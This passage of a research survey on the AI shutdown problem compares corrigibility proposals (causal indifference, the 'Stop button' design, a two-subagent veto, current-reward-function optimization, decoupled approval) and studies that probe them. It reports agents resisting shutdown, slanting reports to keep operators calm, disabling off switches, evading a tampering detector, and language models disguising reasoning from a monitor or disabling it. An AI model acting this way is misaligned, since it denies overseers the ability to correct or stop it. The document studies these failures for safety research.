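The new difficulty is that the agent's plans ignore the operators' reasons for shutting it down. Suppose the servers have a serious fault on 5% of days, and the operators stop the agent on 90% of those days but on only 0.5% of the others. About 90% of real shutdowns then happen during a fault. But the agent plans for a forced shutdown that is equally likely on any day, so it expects only a 5% chance of a fault when it is shut down. It will prepare to shut down a healthy system and put too little work into stopping safely during a fault,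 when the operators are most likely to need it.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce an agent that obeys, can be shut down harmlessly, and leaves its operators vigilant. They call operators vigilant if they order a shutdown whenever continuing is worse than stopping, given what they know. But the proof assumes that an agent with this objective will leave its operators vigilant, which is in doubt when their judgement needs protection.

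The assumption fails in Carey and Everitt's example of an agent that gains directly by manipulating the operator. The causally indifferent agent behaves exactly as the utility-indifferent one did, because intervening on the decision can't remove a gain that doesn't depend on the decision. They also note that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform people properly.

**The wish.** The forum post *Stop button* goes back one step further and intervenes on whether people want to stop the AI. Its formula is:

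```
U = B (as if someone wants to stop the AI)
  + V (as if nobody wants to stop the AI)
```

B is high if someone presses the button and the AI then shuts down, perhaps within a minute. V is the designers' original utility function. Since the AI plans as if it had no influence on what people want, it has no reason to charm or frighten them into wanting something else.

The agent does gain by finding out what people want. The post's author expects it to build an elaborate system for watching them, and to press the button itself once it is sure they want it pressed. It also has a reason to keep people alive, even if their lives are terrible, because the dead can't show what they want. Read literally, "nobody wants to stop the AI" gives every person on Earth a veto.

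The AI's model of the world also needs a separate part that represents wishes. The author suggests one model for physics and another for people, connected only through people's bodies, so that the designers can replace the model of people without changing the model of physics. This is much harder to build than a mechanism that jams a button.

The threat of shutdown no longer restrains an AI that plans this way, so any concern for what people want has to come from V. The AI also gains by influencing what people believe about the button, and the formula doesn't limit it to good arguments. In one of the author's scenarios, people like the AI so much that they destroy the button, which lowers B. In another, the AI persuades them that the button matters, and both terms are high.

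Under the same list, an AI scores high on both terms even if it shuts down on request while its drones go on to kill everyone. The author acknowledges that the design doesn't cover delegated work and suggests subtracting a measure of the AI's impact on the world, but doesn't work the idea out.

A comment on Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a problem that intervening on the owner's wishes does not solve. An AI whose job is to make money for its owner gets the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. It may be doing its job, or it may be bribing the owner to leave it on. If it plans as if the owner's wishes were fixed, it has no reason to bribe the owner. But it still lobbies for the stipend because the stipend makes the owner money, and receiving the stipend still makes the owner less willing to turn it off.

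*Stop button* also raises the possibility of intervening earlier in the causal chain, by having the AI plan as if everyone trusted it, so that it had no reason to manipulate their trust. It notes that trust is harder to define than reaching for a button. Such an AI would also have no reason to earn trust or to correct a mistake that made people trust it too little.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, *Corrigibility*'s lead author, argued at length with the post's author in the comments, beginning with an example. On Monday the AI's work is going badly, and it would like to be shut down for the sake of B. It doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because their wish to shut it down wouldn't count if the AI had caused it. On Tuesday the AI starts something monstrous, and people want to stop it. By the same reasoning it should lock the doors, because it caused this wish too. Soares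 couldn't see how the AI would treat a wish it had caused as a real order on Tuesday without having a reason to cause one on Monday.

The author's answer depends on how the AI is trained. The designers run a simulation in which the AI follows its current policy, including any alarming actions that result. At some point they set people's wishes to "stop" and train the AI to let itself be stopped. If people already want to stop it, setting the wish changes nothing. The AI therefore practices obeying wishes that have visible causes, and is penalized for locking the doors to avoid being stopped.

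This is a good answer as long as the AI can't tell a forced wish from a natural one. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same assumption in their causal counterfactual, where the agent must be unable to distinguish the auxiliary event from the real one. They prove that the agent switches to the reward attached to the real event once that event is certain to happen whatever the agent does. This is enough if someone has already pressed the button, but it guarantees nothing if the operators want to stop the agent and could still be dissuaded by a soothing message.

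Soares next argued that the AI would test people. It doesn't know whether it is in a "stop" run or a "continue" run, and preparing for both takes a lot of resources, so it might do better to frighten people at the start and watch whether they try to press the button. The author replied that the AI would learn in training that its actions don't affect people's wishes, so it wouldn't expect to learn anything by frightening them. Soares thought an AI that was generally good at explaining what it sees would work out that something hidden was controlling people, and look for ways to reveal it.

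When challenged, the author corrected the original description twice. In the corrected version, people who don't want to stop the AI at the start of a run can change their minds partway through, so their initial calm reveals little. The author also pointed out that people who want to press an accessible button will usually just press it, which gives the AI an easier way to get information than terrifying them, but conceded that some manipulation might still make them press it sooner.

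Soares had the stronger argument in this exchange, because the corrections don't remove a dilemma in the design. If forced wishes ignore everything the AI does, it learns nothing by provoking people, but the people in training behave unlike any real operators. Having forced wishes follow natural reactions wherever possible makes the training more realistic, but then the AI can provoke people to find out which kind of run it is in.

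His last objection is that in training, people's wishes never depend on what the AI does, but in deployment they do. A capable AI would notice this, conclude that its training was over, and find itself in a situation that its utility function doesn't cover. It might then wait for the interventions to return and prevent people from shutting it down in the meantime. The author argued that the training never rewards the AI for believing that it influences people's wishes. Soares answered that evolution never selected for inventing condoms either, but people invented them using general abilities that had been selected for other reasons.

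The author thought a neural network might learn an exception for this one topic, and that an AI that shuts down soon after someone tries to stop it has little time to drift from its training, but also admitted underestimating the problem. This is the most serious of Soares's objections for present-day systems, which learn their behavior from training and often seem to recognize tests, as the shutdown tests of 2026 found. It has less force against a planner that explicitly applies the intervention each time it compares plans, though nobody knows how to build a leading system that way. Such a planner can model how its actions affect people and still leave that effect out of the score.

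Soares became more favorable to this approach. He agreed that if an AI assumes it can't affect whether people want to stop it, it has no reason to hide that its goals conflict with theirs. This helps operators, who need to know what they are judging, but it depends on an assumption that is false whenever people are paying attention.

A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, generalizes the idea by proposing to reward the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for outcomes. This would let people control much more than an off switch. It also makes the training problem worse, because the number of possible wishes grows exponentially and most of them are unlike anything real people want. The author later accepted that this was a serious problem.

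### Two subagents with a veto

Adding the two scores also lets a large gain in N outweigh a loss in S. If the unstoppable helper raised N by 1,000 instead of 1, the agent would build it despite losing 100 in S. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell replace the sum with a veto. They split the agent into two subagents, and it takes an action only if both agree. Otherwise it falls back on a default, such as doing nothing. One subagent maximizes normal utility as if the button will certainly stay up, and the other maximizes shutdown utility as if the button will certainly go down. The second subagent vetoes the unstoppable helper no matter how much work the helper would do.

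Each subagent is certain of the button's final state, so each agrees to give the other full control if that state turns out to be different. Wentworth and Lorell argue that neither subagent will try to influence the button, because each believes its actions can't affect it, but they call this the least certain of their claims. For a button that someone could press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell would add a subagent for each possible moment.

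Requiring the agent only to keep the chance of a press constant would be weaker. As Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an agent could cause presses in some situations and prevent equally many in others. Suppose operators would stop the server agent on 20 days in 100. By choosing what they hear, the agent could make those the 20 days on which it had least to gain from running. The operators would still stop it on 20 days, but they would no longer control which ones. An agent that plans as if the button were already set has no reason to do this.

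Wentworth and Lorell's proposal still applies the intervention to the button, so Taylor's second problem returns inside the first subagent. That subagent expects the button to stay up and the operators to cut the power if they are worried, so it wants to mislead them. The second subagent has no reason to object, because it is certain of a shutdown and loses nothing if the operators are misled. The intervention could apply to the decision instead, but the veto would still add no protection for the operators' beliefs, because neither subagent represents them. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their agent doesn't try to keep the button working or the operators alive.

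The veto can also block useful work. A commenter describes an investment that loses 1 point now and gains 10 in every later step. The subagent that expects a shutdown at the next step counts only the loss and vetoes the investment. Wentworth correctly replied that this depends on how the designers write the shutdown utility, but that adds a requirement to a function that nobody yet knows how to write.

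### Why the bad bets are hard to remove

Bad bets also arise in cases other than Taylor's die. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers two reasonable conditions. Under the indifference condition, the agent prefers plan A to plan B if A is better both when a certain event happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how the plans affect the event's probability. Under the betting condition, if two plans make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

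The original proof uses two countries at war and a persuasive courier. A commenter translated it into shutdown terms, which fit the server agent. The agent can write a report that alarms or reassures the operators, and it can set up long-term work or do work that it can interrupt without loss. The last column below adds the score under causal indifference with equal weights, assuming that a forced order brings the same payoffs as a real one.

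| Plan | Utility if it continues | Utility if stopped | Chance of continuing | Real average | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming report, long-term work | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Alarming report, interruptible work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reassuring report, interruptible work | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reassuring report, long-term work | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

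After an alarming report, the operators will probably stop the agent, so the betting condition favors interruptible work. Given interruptible work, the indifference condition favors a reassuring report, which is 0.1 better whether or not they stop the agent. But after a reassuring report, they will probably let the agent continue, so the betting condition favors long-term work. Given long-term work, the indifference condition favors an alarming report again, so an agent that tried to satisfy both conditions would repeat this cycle forever.

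Causal indifference satisfies the indifference condition but not the betting condition. The agent chooses one of the two plans that score 0.5, but each actually earns 0.1 on average when 0.8 was available. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and this loss is a clear example.

The proof works for any event whose probability the agent can change, including a press, an attempt, a decision or a wish, but the agent's mistake depends on which event is chosen. If the intervention is on the button, the agent misjudges whether a press will work, which seldom matters in everyday planning. Intervening on the decision or the wish makes it misjudge how operators will react to its conduct, which affects nearly everything it does. *Stop button* gives the example of someone betting the AI $100,000 that people won't shut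 it down if it does something very unsafe. The AI would plan as if its conduct didn't affect the odds of shutdown, and might do the unsafe thing to win the bet.

Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that knows the true odds and trades against the other two, but he didn't know whether this change would bring back the motive to influence the button. This subagent would restore the knowledge that the intervention was meant to keep out of the agent's plans.

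The commenter who translated the proof would rather drop the betting condition. Suppose an AI tasked with raising human intelligence can either run careful trials or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and makes people love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so the betting condition favors the virus. To avoid this, the commenter proposes a weighted sum of two interventions, much like causal indifference. But the virus works sooner because it gets around people's worries about the treatment. That advantage remains when the AI plans as if the operators had already decided to let it continue, so the AI would still release the virus.

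## Can current-reward-function optimization treat a shutdown decision as one more update?

Causal indifference makes the agent plan as if something outside its influence had already set the operators' shutdown decision. Current-reward-function optimization instead keeps the decision in the agent's model of the world and has the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the reward function it will have later. If a shutdown order is only a change to that later reward function, the agent should also gain nothing by preventing it.

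### Judging the future by today's goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take actions that collect as much reward as possible. A reward function, usually a computer program, computes the reward from the state of the world. People need to be able to edit this program because they rarely get it right the first time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies what an agent gains by editing the program or by keeping people from editing it. A standard agent adds up whatever reward it will receive, so it benefits from any edit that makes reward easier to get. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent also gains by keeping people from ending its tampering.

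Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function it has now. With S_t for the state at step t, θ_t for the reward function in force then, and k for the present step, the two agents maximize:

```
Standard agent:                         sum over t > k of R(S_t; θ_t)
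Current-reward-function optimization:   sum over t > k of R(S_t; θ_k)
```

Shutdown fits this scheme fairly naturally. Hudson notes that shutting an agent down resembles changing its goal, which in turn resembles replacing it with another agent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a terminal through which people send an agent improved reward functions. The terminal can have an emergency button that sends a reward function they prepared earlier for stopping the agent. The agent earns reward for its work until someone presses the button, and then it halts because it earns reward only for halting.

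How the agent acts before the shutdown button is pressed depends on whether it takes its own change of goal into account when planning. Everitt and colleagues call agents that do so TI-considering and agents that don't TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency, meaning that the agent's goal changes over time. A TI-considering agent expects to halt after a shutdown order and evaluates that outcome with its current reward function, which gives no reward for halting. A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it will pursue its current goal in all its later actions too.

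Suppose the server agent again chooses between an honest report and a slanted one, and the stopping function awards h points for a halt. Slanting the report loses the agent one point of work but makes a shutdown less likely. With the same numbers as before, the standard agent slants its report if h is below 7.75, and if h is above 10 it would rather alarm the operators into stopping it. The considering agent never counts h, so it slants its report whatever h is. The ignoring agent compares only the work, 10 points for an honest report against 9 for a slanted one, so it reports honestly.

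The ignoring agent averages over both successes and failures, so it also avoids the gamble that the compensating reward gave the other agent an incentive to take. The designers don't have to calculate a compensating reward either.

### Rocks, diamonds and the user tile

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. Each parameter has its own tile, and the agent flips the parameter's sign by stepping on that tile. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. The user's tile lies on the short route from the agent's start to the rocks and diamonds, but the agent can walk around it.

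| Agent | User tile | Parameter tiles | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Can undo any correction afterwards | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Walks around it | Avoids them | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Does not avoid it | Does not use them | Diamonds |

These conclusions are deduced from what an optimal agent would do, rather than measured in trained agents. The considering agent protects a mistaken goal from the one person who could correct it, but it would also protect a good goal from an accident, so Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of variant to the designer. For shutdown, the considering agent is clearly the wrong choice, because it would treat the operators as a hazard.

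The ignoring agent gets its correction partly by luck. It steps on the user's tile because the tile is on its path. If the user stood two steps off the path, the agent would walk past and keep collecting rocks. Likewise, an ignoring server agent won't hide its faults from the operators if doing so would set back its work at all, but it also won't take a minute away from its work to point them out.

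### What operators do besides sending the update

The ignoring agent has no motive to influence the update if two assumptions hold. First, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Second, reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. For the considering agent, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with the function to learn something from the user's reaction. They acknowledge that many real settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

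A program in the agent's memory can come close to being private, but a decision by the operators can't. People who have decided to stop an agent also revoke its passwords, warn its customers and cancel the order for new machines. These measures change the state of the world, and the agent's present reward function scores that state whether or not an update ever arrives:

```
[Action] → Beliefs → Decision → New reward function   (the agent ignores this)
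                        |
                        └→ Access, warnings, resources → State → <Score>
```

Suppose the server agent has two days of work, worth 4 points on the first day and 6 on the second, and the operators read its report overnight. After an honest report, they decide to stop it half the time. A reassuring report reduces that to a tenth of the time but loses the agent half a point of work on the first day. If the operators' decision only replaced the reward function, the ignoring agent would expect 10 points from honesty and 9.5 from reassurance, so it would be honest.

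But when these operators decide to stop the agent, they also revoke its access to the customer database, which reduces the value of the second day's work to 1 point. Honesty now earns 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5, and reassurance earns 3.5 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 9, so the agent reassures them. The result would be the same if the operators never sent the new reward function. Reassurance earns more whenever losing access reduces the value of the second day's work by more than 1.25 points.

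Even if operators take no such measures, the agent's plans may assume that they will. The ignoring agent plans as if it will keep working after the order, so it has to predict how people treat a machine that carries on after they have told it to stop. Holtman describes simulations of a similar agent in which the people it models physically attack it because they have no working terminal, much as Taylor expected operators to resist after a failed press. The real agent would halt, so nobody would need to attack it. But its plans determine how it behaves before the order, and they give it a reason to keep people calm.

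Holtman's general method for making an agent indifferent to something is to find every path that runs through it to the score, then delete or reroute the arrows. To be indifferent to the operators' decision, the agent would have to plan as if its access, customers and budget didn't depend on it. This amounts to the causal intervention on the decision, so the agent would again misjudge how people respond to its conduct. Keeping the decision secret until the update arrives would also help, but then the operators couldn't take precautions in case the update failed.

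Hudson makes an assumption similar to privacy, that two agents with different goals cause the same outcomes if they take the same actions. Hudson expects that when this assumption fails in practice, the failure will favor agents that accept correction, because people will cooperate with them more readily. This is probably true, but that cooperation also rewards an agent for appearing to accept correction.

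The assumption about reward also fails if the current reward function gives a bonus for every week in which the operators keep the agent authorized. The agent then gains directly from their decision, and ignoring future updates doesn't remove the bonus.

Holtman also points out that an agent can be indifferent to the terminal's signal and still have an incentive to use the terminal for scrap metal. The proposed remedy is to put the terminal far from the agent's factory and provide a supply of metal nearby that is easier to get. The operators' time is a similar resource. If the server agent can finish its work faster by asking them for help, it may use up the afternoon they had set aside to review the agent.

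Designers might instead treat the operators' judgement as the reward function, and have the agent score the future by the operators' current judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach for people whose preferences an AI can change, and cites closely related work by Everitt and colleagues. It finds that the approach removes the direct incentive to change anyone's mind but can lock people into the views they already have. In the paper's example, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when an AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories and draws him back in if he loses interest.

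Operators who like cheerful summaries could get stuck in the same way. The agent would keep writing cheerful summaries because today's operators rate them highly, and the summaries would make the operators less likely to ever see a reason to stop it. Asking the operators again every month might not help, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a person who is already locked in may repeat the same preference.

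### An agent that doesn't expect to stop

The ignoring agent also does nothing to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose the server agent can move a database in one pass, which is worth 11 points but loses customers' data if interrupted, or in stages, which is worth 10 points and can stop safely at any time. The ignoring agent chooses the single pass even if it knows that the operators will stop it at noon. At noon its reward function changes to one that rewards halting safely, but half the data is already in transit. A better stopping function can't fix this, because it only takes effect when the order arrives. The causally indifferent agent would have counted the loss in advance, in the half of its score that assumes a shutdown.

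Everitt and colleagues concede that the ignoring agent lacks this sort of foresight. Agents that plan for several possible future goals, including those that optimize the reward function their operators would have chosen, may take more care to avoid side effects.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found the same weakness in trained agents. It compared four learning algorithms in settings where something overrides the agent's actions. Overriding an agent's actions differs from replacing its reward function, but both raise the question of whether the agent takes the interference into account.

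In a gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value an action as if the agent will freely choose its next one. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, and the evolution strategy scores whole policies by the reward they collect.

In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky stood on the agent's path. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An agent that ignores interference ignores both correction by its supervisor and damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt explain that an algorithm can get both cases right only if its designers can choose which kinds of interference it treats as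 part of the world. For shutdown, designers would have to distinguish the operators' orders from every other cause of a halt.

Langlois and Everitt's third environment shows an advantage of ignoring the supervisor. An agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit it in both, and the supervisor consistently caught them. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are preferable, even though they earn less reward, because they make the flaw obvious. Operators would learn much more from such an agent than from one that plans around their reaction,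 at least while the agent loses only the task when they become suspicious.

### From theory to learning systems

Current-reward-function optimization remained mostly theoretical for years. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) note that none of the earlier work they cite evaluated it in practice, and they build a version for standard learning algorithms in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When an agent receives a reward that its own reward model did not predict, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies' behavior by the agent's current estimate of value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

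In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. One of the gridworlds was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raised the observed reward for rocks to +10. Ordinary learners pursued such altered rewards. The method needs some initial experience with unaltered rewards, and without it performed no better than an ordinary learner.

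This version has no user tile, so it tests whether an agent resists a corrupt reward, not whether it accepts a correction. The filter would probably reject a correction. Suppose the operators began to reward the server agent for halting. The copy that learned from this would halt and score about 0 by the agent's current estimate, while the other would keep working and score 10. The agent would discard the operators' correction, much as the considering agent walks around the user. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. Designers could let the operators' orders bypass the filter, but then the agent would need a reliable way to recognize those orders.

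Hudson's method is closer to the ignoring variant, because it scores each action as if the agent will refuse updates and keep its original goal. Hudson tested it on Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, using coding tasks that the models could pass only by exploiting the tests. He warned the models in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected a plan to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code.

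When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal, the models tried to disguise their reasoning in about 16% of cases. When it also included instructions for disabling the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, these rates fell to 0.1% and 1%. The models still planned to cheat about 92% of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of them.

This is better evidence about the operators' decision than any of the gridworlds provide, because a model that disguises its reasoning is trying to control what its overseer knows. But Hudson changed only the prompt, so the result may reflect how well the models follow instructions more than the goals training would give them. The monitor's suspicion also had only one consequence, shutdown. Suspicious human operators can also cut a model's budget or give its work to another system. A test that included such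 losses would show whether the models go back to disguising their reasoning.

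## Can decoupled approval protect the operators' judgement?

Many AI systems learn from people's ratings instead of a programmed reward function. This rewards a system for influencing the raters, because training strengthens whatever earned a high rating, deserved or not. Decoupled approval weakens this incentive by having people rate an action other than the one the agent carried out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, mainly to stop agents from tampering with the mechanism that delivers the ratings. If it also worked when the agent influenced the raters, it could protect the kind of judgement operators use to decide on a shutdown.

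### One action to carry out, another to rate

Approval here means a rating of how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences. Since the rater has considered those consequences, training can favor the highest-rated action at each step and ignore later ratings. Researchers call this myopic, or short-horizon, optimization.

A short horizon doesn't keep an action from affecting its own rating. If the server agent sends a report and the operators rate it after reading it, a flattering report can raise its own score. They could rate every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait:

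1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It samples an action, a, from its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. It then samples another action, the query k, independently from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, which may interfere with the ratings.
4. People rate k, and the agent receives their rating, possibly corrupted by a.
5. Training adjusts the policy using only the rating of k.

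In the policy-gradient version, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, the last step is:

```
θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)
```

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that define the policy, α is the step size, d is the rating the agent receives, and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s. The gradient, ∇ log π(k | s), is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely, so a higher rating pushes the policy further toward k.

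Now suppose that the action a adds some amount c to whatever rating comes in. If the true rating of the query is δ(s, k), the agent receives δ(s, k) + c, and the average adjustment is proportional to:

```
E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)]
    = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]
    = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)]
```

The first step works because the agent sampled a and k independently, so c is independent of k. The second works because the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely, and adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the average update. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, however large it is. In ordinary approval training, k and a are the same action, so c depends on k and doesn't cancel.

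Uesato and colleagues checked this in an example with two actions. The desired action deserves a rating of 1. The other deserves 0, but carrying it out adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. The decoupled learner favored the desired action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs, while the ordinary approval learner did so in none.

A version based on Q-learning met the same standard in 98% of runs with an extra correction, but in only 15% without it. The agent sampled the action and the query independently at each step, but both depended on a policy that changed during training. When the agent was often taking the corrupting action, it was also often asking about it, so those queries tended to coincide with inflated ratings. The correction makes updates smaller for queries that the agent makes often.

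Counterfactual oracles use a related kind of decoupling, because their designers never train them on an answer that a human supervisor has seen.

### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiments in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe. In most simulations, the agent can't tamper with the channel that delivers its reward. In REALab, the feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. Kumar and colleagues meant the blocks to stand for human raters, and moving a block to stand for changing what a person prefers or reports.

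In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the number of points the agent actually earned.

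| Agent | Source of its feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Rewards, through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | Rewards minus a penalty, through the blocks | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradient | Ratings of the action it carried out, through the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | Ratings of a separate query, through the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |
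| Secure baseline | True rewards, through a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The approval agent collected apples until its route took it past a block, and then picked it up. It didn't go looking for blocks because training gave it no credit for later ratings. The decoupled agent tampered no more often than the secure baseline, which gained nothing by touching the blocks and presumably moved them by accident.

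Using approval with a short horizon therefore produced most of the improvement, from 78% to 18%, and decoupling removed the remaining 18%. The difference in return between the two approval agents is too small to mean much, since each result averages two training runs that could differ by almost a full point.

The tampering detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Soares and colleagues expected much the same of penalties for deception. The decoupled agent did better even though its rater didn't try to recognize tampering.

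In another task, Seek-Avoid, both policy-gradient approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the rater, which they had trained to disapprove of tampering, so there was little tampering left for decoupling to prevent. Decoupling made a larger difference in a set of 1,000 small, randomly generated problems. The decoupled agent succeeded in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent succeeded in 35%.

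The ratings in these experiments came from a neural network rather than a person. The network had learned the task from the true rewards, and nothing the agent did could change the rating it produced for an action. The results show that decoupling can protect reliable ratings on their way to the agent, which in the shutdown case corresponds to protecting the sensor.

### Replacing the blocks with a person

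Suppose the server agent can send an honest report, which deserves a rating of 1, or a persuasive one, which deserves 0. Let p be the probability that it has just sent a persuasive report when the operators rate the query. If persuasion puts them in a good mood and adds 5 points to every rating, the average rating rises by 5p whichever report the query is about, so the honest report still averages 1 point more.

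But persuasion may raise the operators' approval of persuasive reports only. A query about an honest report then still earns 1, while a query about a persuasive report earns 5 if the operators have just read a persuasive report and 0 otherwise. If the probability that they have just read one is p, the query about a persuasive report earns 5p on average, which is more than 1 when p exceeds 0.2.

| Probability of persuasion, p | Every rating lifted: honest / persuasive | Only persuasion lifted: honest / persuasive | Training favors in the second case |
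|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 | Honesty |
| 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Neither |
| 0.25 | 2.25 / 1.25 | 1 / 1.25 | Persuasion |
| 0.5 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 1 / 2.5 | Persuasion |

Whether the agent learns to persuade more or less depends on which side of the threshold it starts. For a policy with these two actions, the update pushes toward persuasion in proportion to p(1 − p)(5p − 1), which is negative below 0.2 and positive above it. On average, an agent that starts by slanting a tenth of its reports will learn to slant fewer, which makes persuasion even less rewarding, while one that starts at a quarter will learn to slant more and more.

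Uesato and colleagues call an action like this "self-aggrandizing", meaning that it raises the received rating specifically for queries about that same action. They acknowledge that such actions violate the assumption behind their proof, and they consider that assumption too strong for many real settings. They suggest that a weaker guarantee might hold as long as the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step. In the server example, the probability would have to be below 20%.

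Decoupling still helps here. Ordinary approval training would favor a persuasive report however rarely the agent tried it, because the report would always earn 5 points. But the threshold under decoupling falls as the agent becomes more persuasive, and is only 2% if persuasion adds 50 points instead of 5.

The threshold also falls if persuasion lasts. Suppose one persuasive report affects the operators' ratings for ten rounds, including the current one. Their ratings are then affected whenever at least one of the last ten reports was persuasive, and the chance of that exceeds 20% once the agent slants about 2.2% of its reports. This is probably closer to the truth than assuming persuasion wears off at once, because people don't usually forget what they have read by the next rating.

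The REALab blocks couldn't represent this problem well. Kumar and colleagues explain that an agent can use them to change the current feedback or shift all later feedback by a constant, but not to permanently raise the feedback for one particular action. Human opinion seems much more likely to shift selectively. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that persuades its user to distrust sources that might criticize it. The user would then give a lower rating to an honest report that relied on those sources, without changing their other ratings.

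Reports are harder to rate safely than movements. A person can rate an agent's pushing a block by reading a description, without the block moving. But the obvious way to ask operators about a report is to show it to them, and reading a persuasive draft may persuade them as much as receiving the final version would. If so, reading the draft raises its rating to 5 whatever the agent actually sent, and decoupling no longer protects the operators' judgement.

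The operators could rate a description instead, such as "a report that leaves out Tuesday's outage". But whoever writes the description has to know about the outage, and if the agent writes it, the agent can slant it too.

### What the raters have to know

Kumar and colleagues distinguish secure feedback, which reaches the agent unchanged, from accurate feedback, which matches what the person wants. Decoupled approval deals with insecure feedback and assumes that the original rating is accurate. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption, and their theory assumes that the user knows the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term effects.

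This assumption is reasonable for someone studying blocks, but it removes most of the problem with shutdown decisions, because operators who knew the servers that well would be hard to mislead with a slanted report. The method therefore assumes that the operators are already well informed, which is the condition it would need to protect.

Suppose the agent's reports have convinced the operators that the backup system works, when it failed a week ago. They rate "skip tonight's manual backup" at 0.8, although they would rate it 0 if they knew about the failure. Asking about an action that the agent didn't carry out makes no difference, because the operators judge every query about backups with the same false belief. The error also doesn't cancel out as a constant would, because it raises the rating for skipping a backup and lowers the rating for running one.

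Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a supervisor relies on inaccurate news. The supervisor's approval becomes unreliable, but a reward based on their bank balance doesn't. A shutdown decision has no equivalent of the bank balance, because it is itself a judgement based on what the operators believe.

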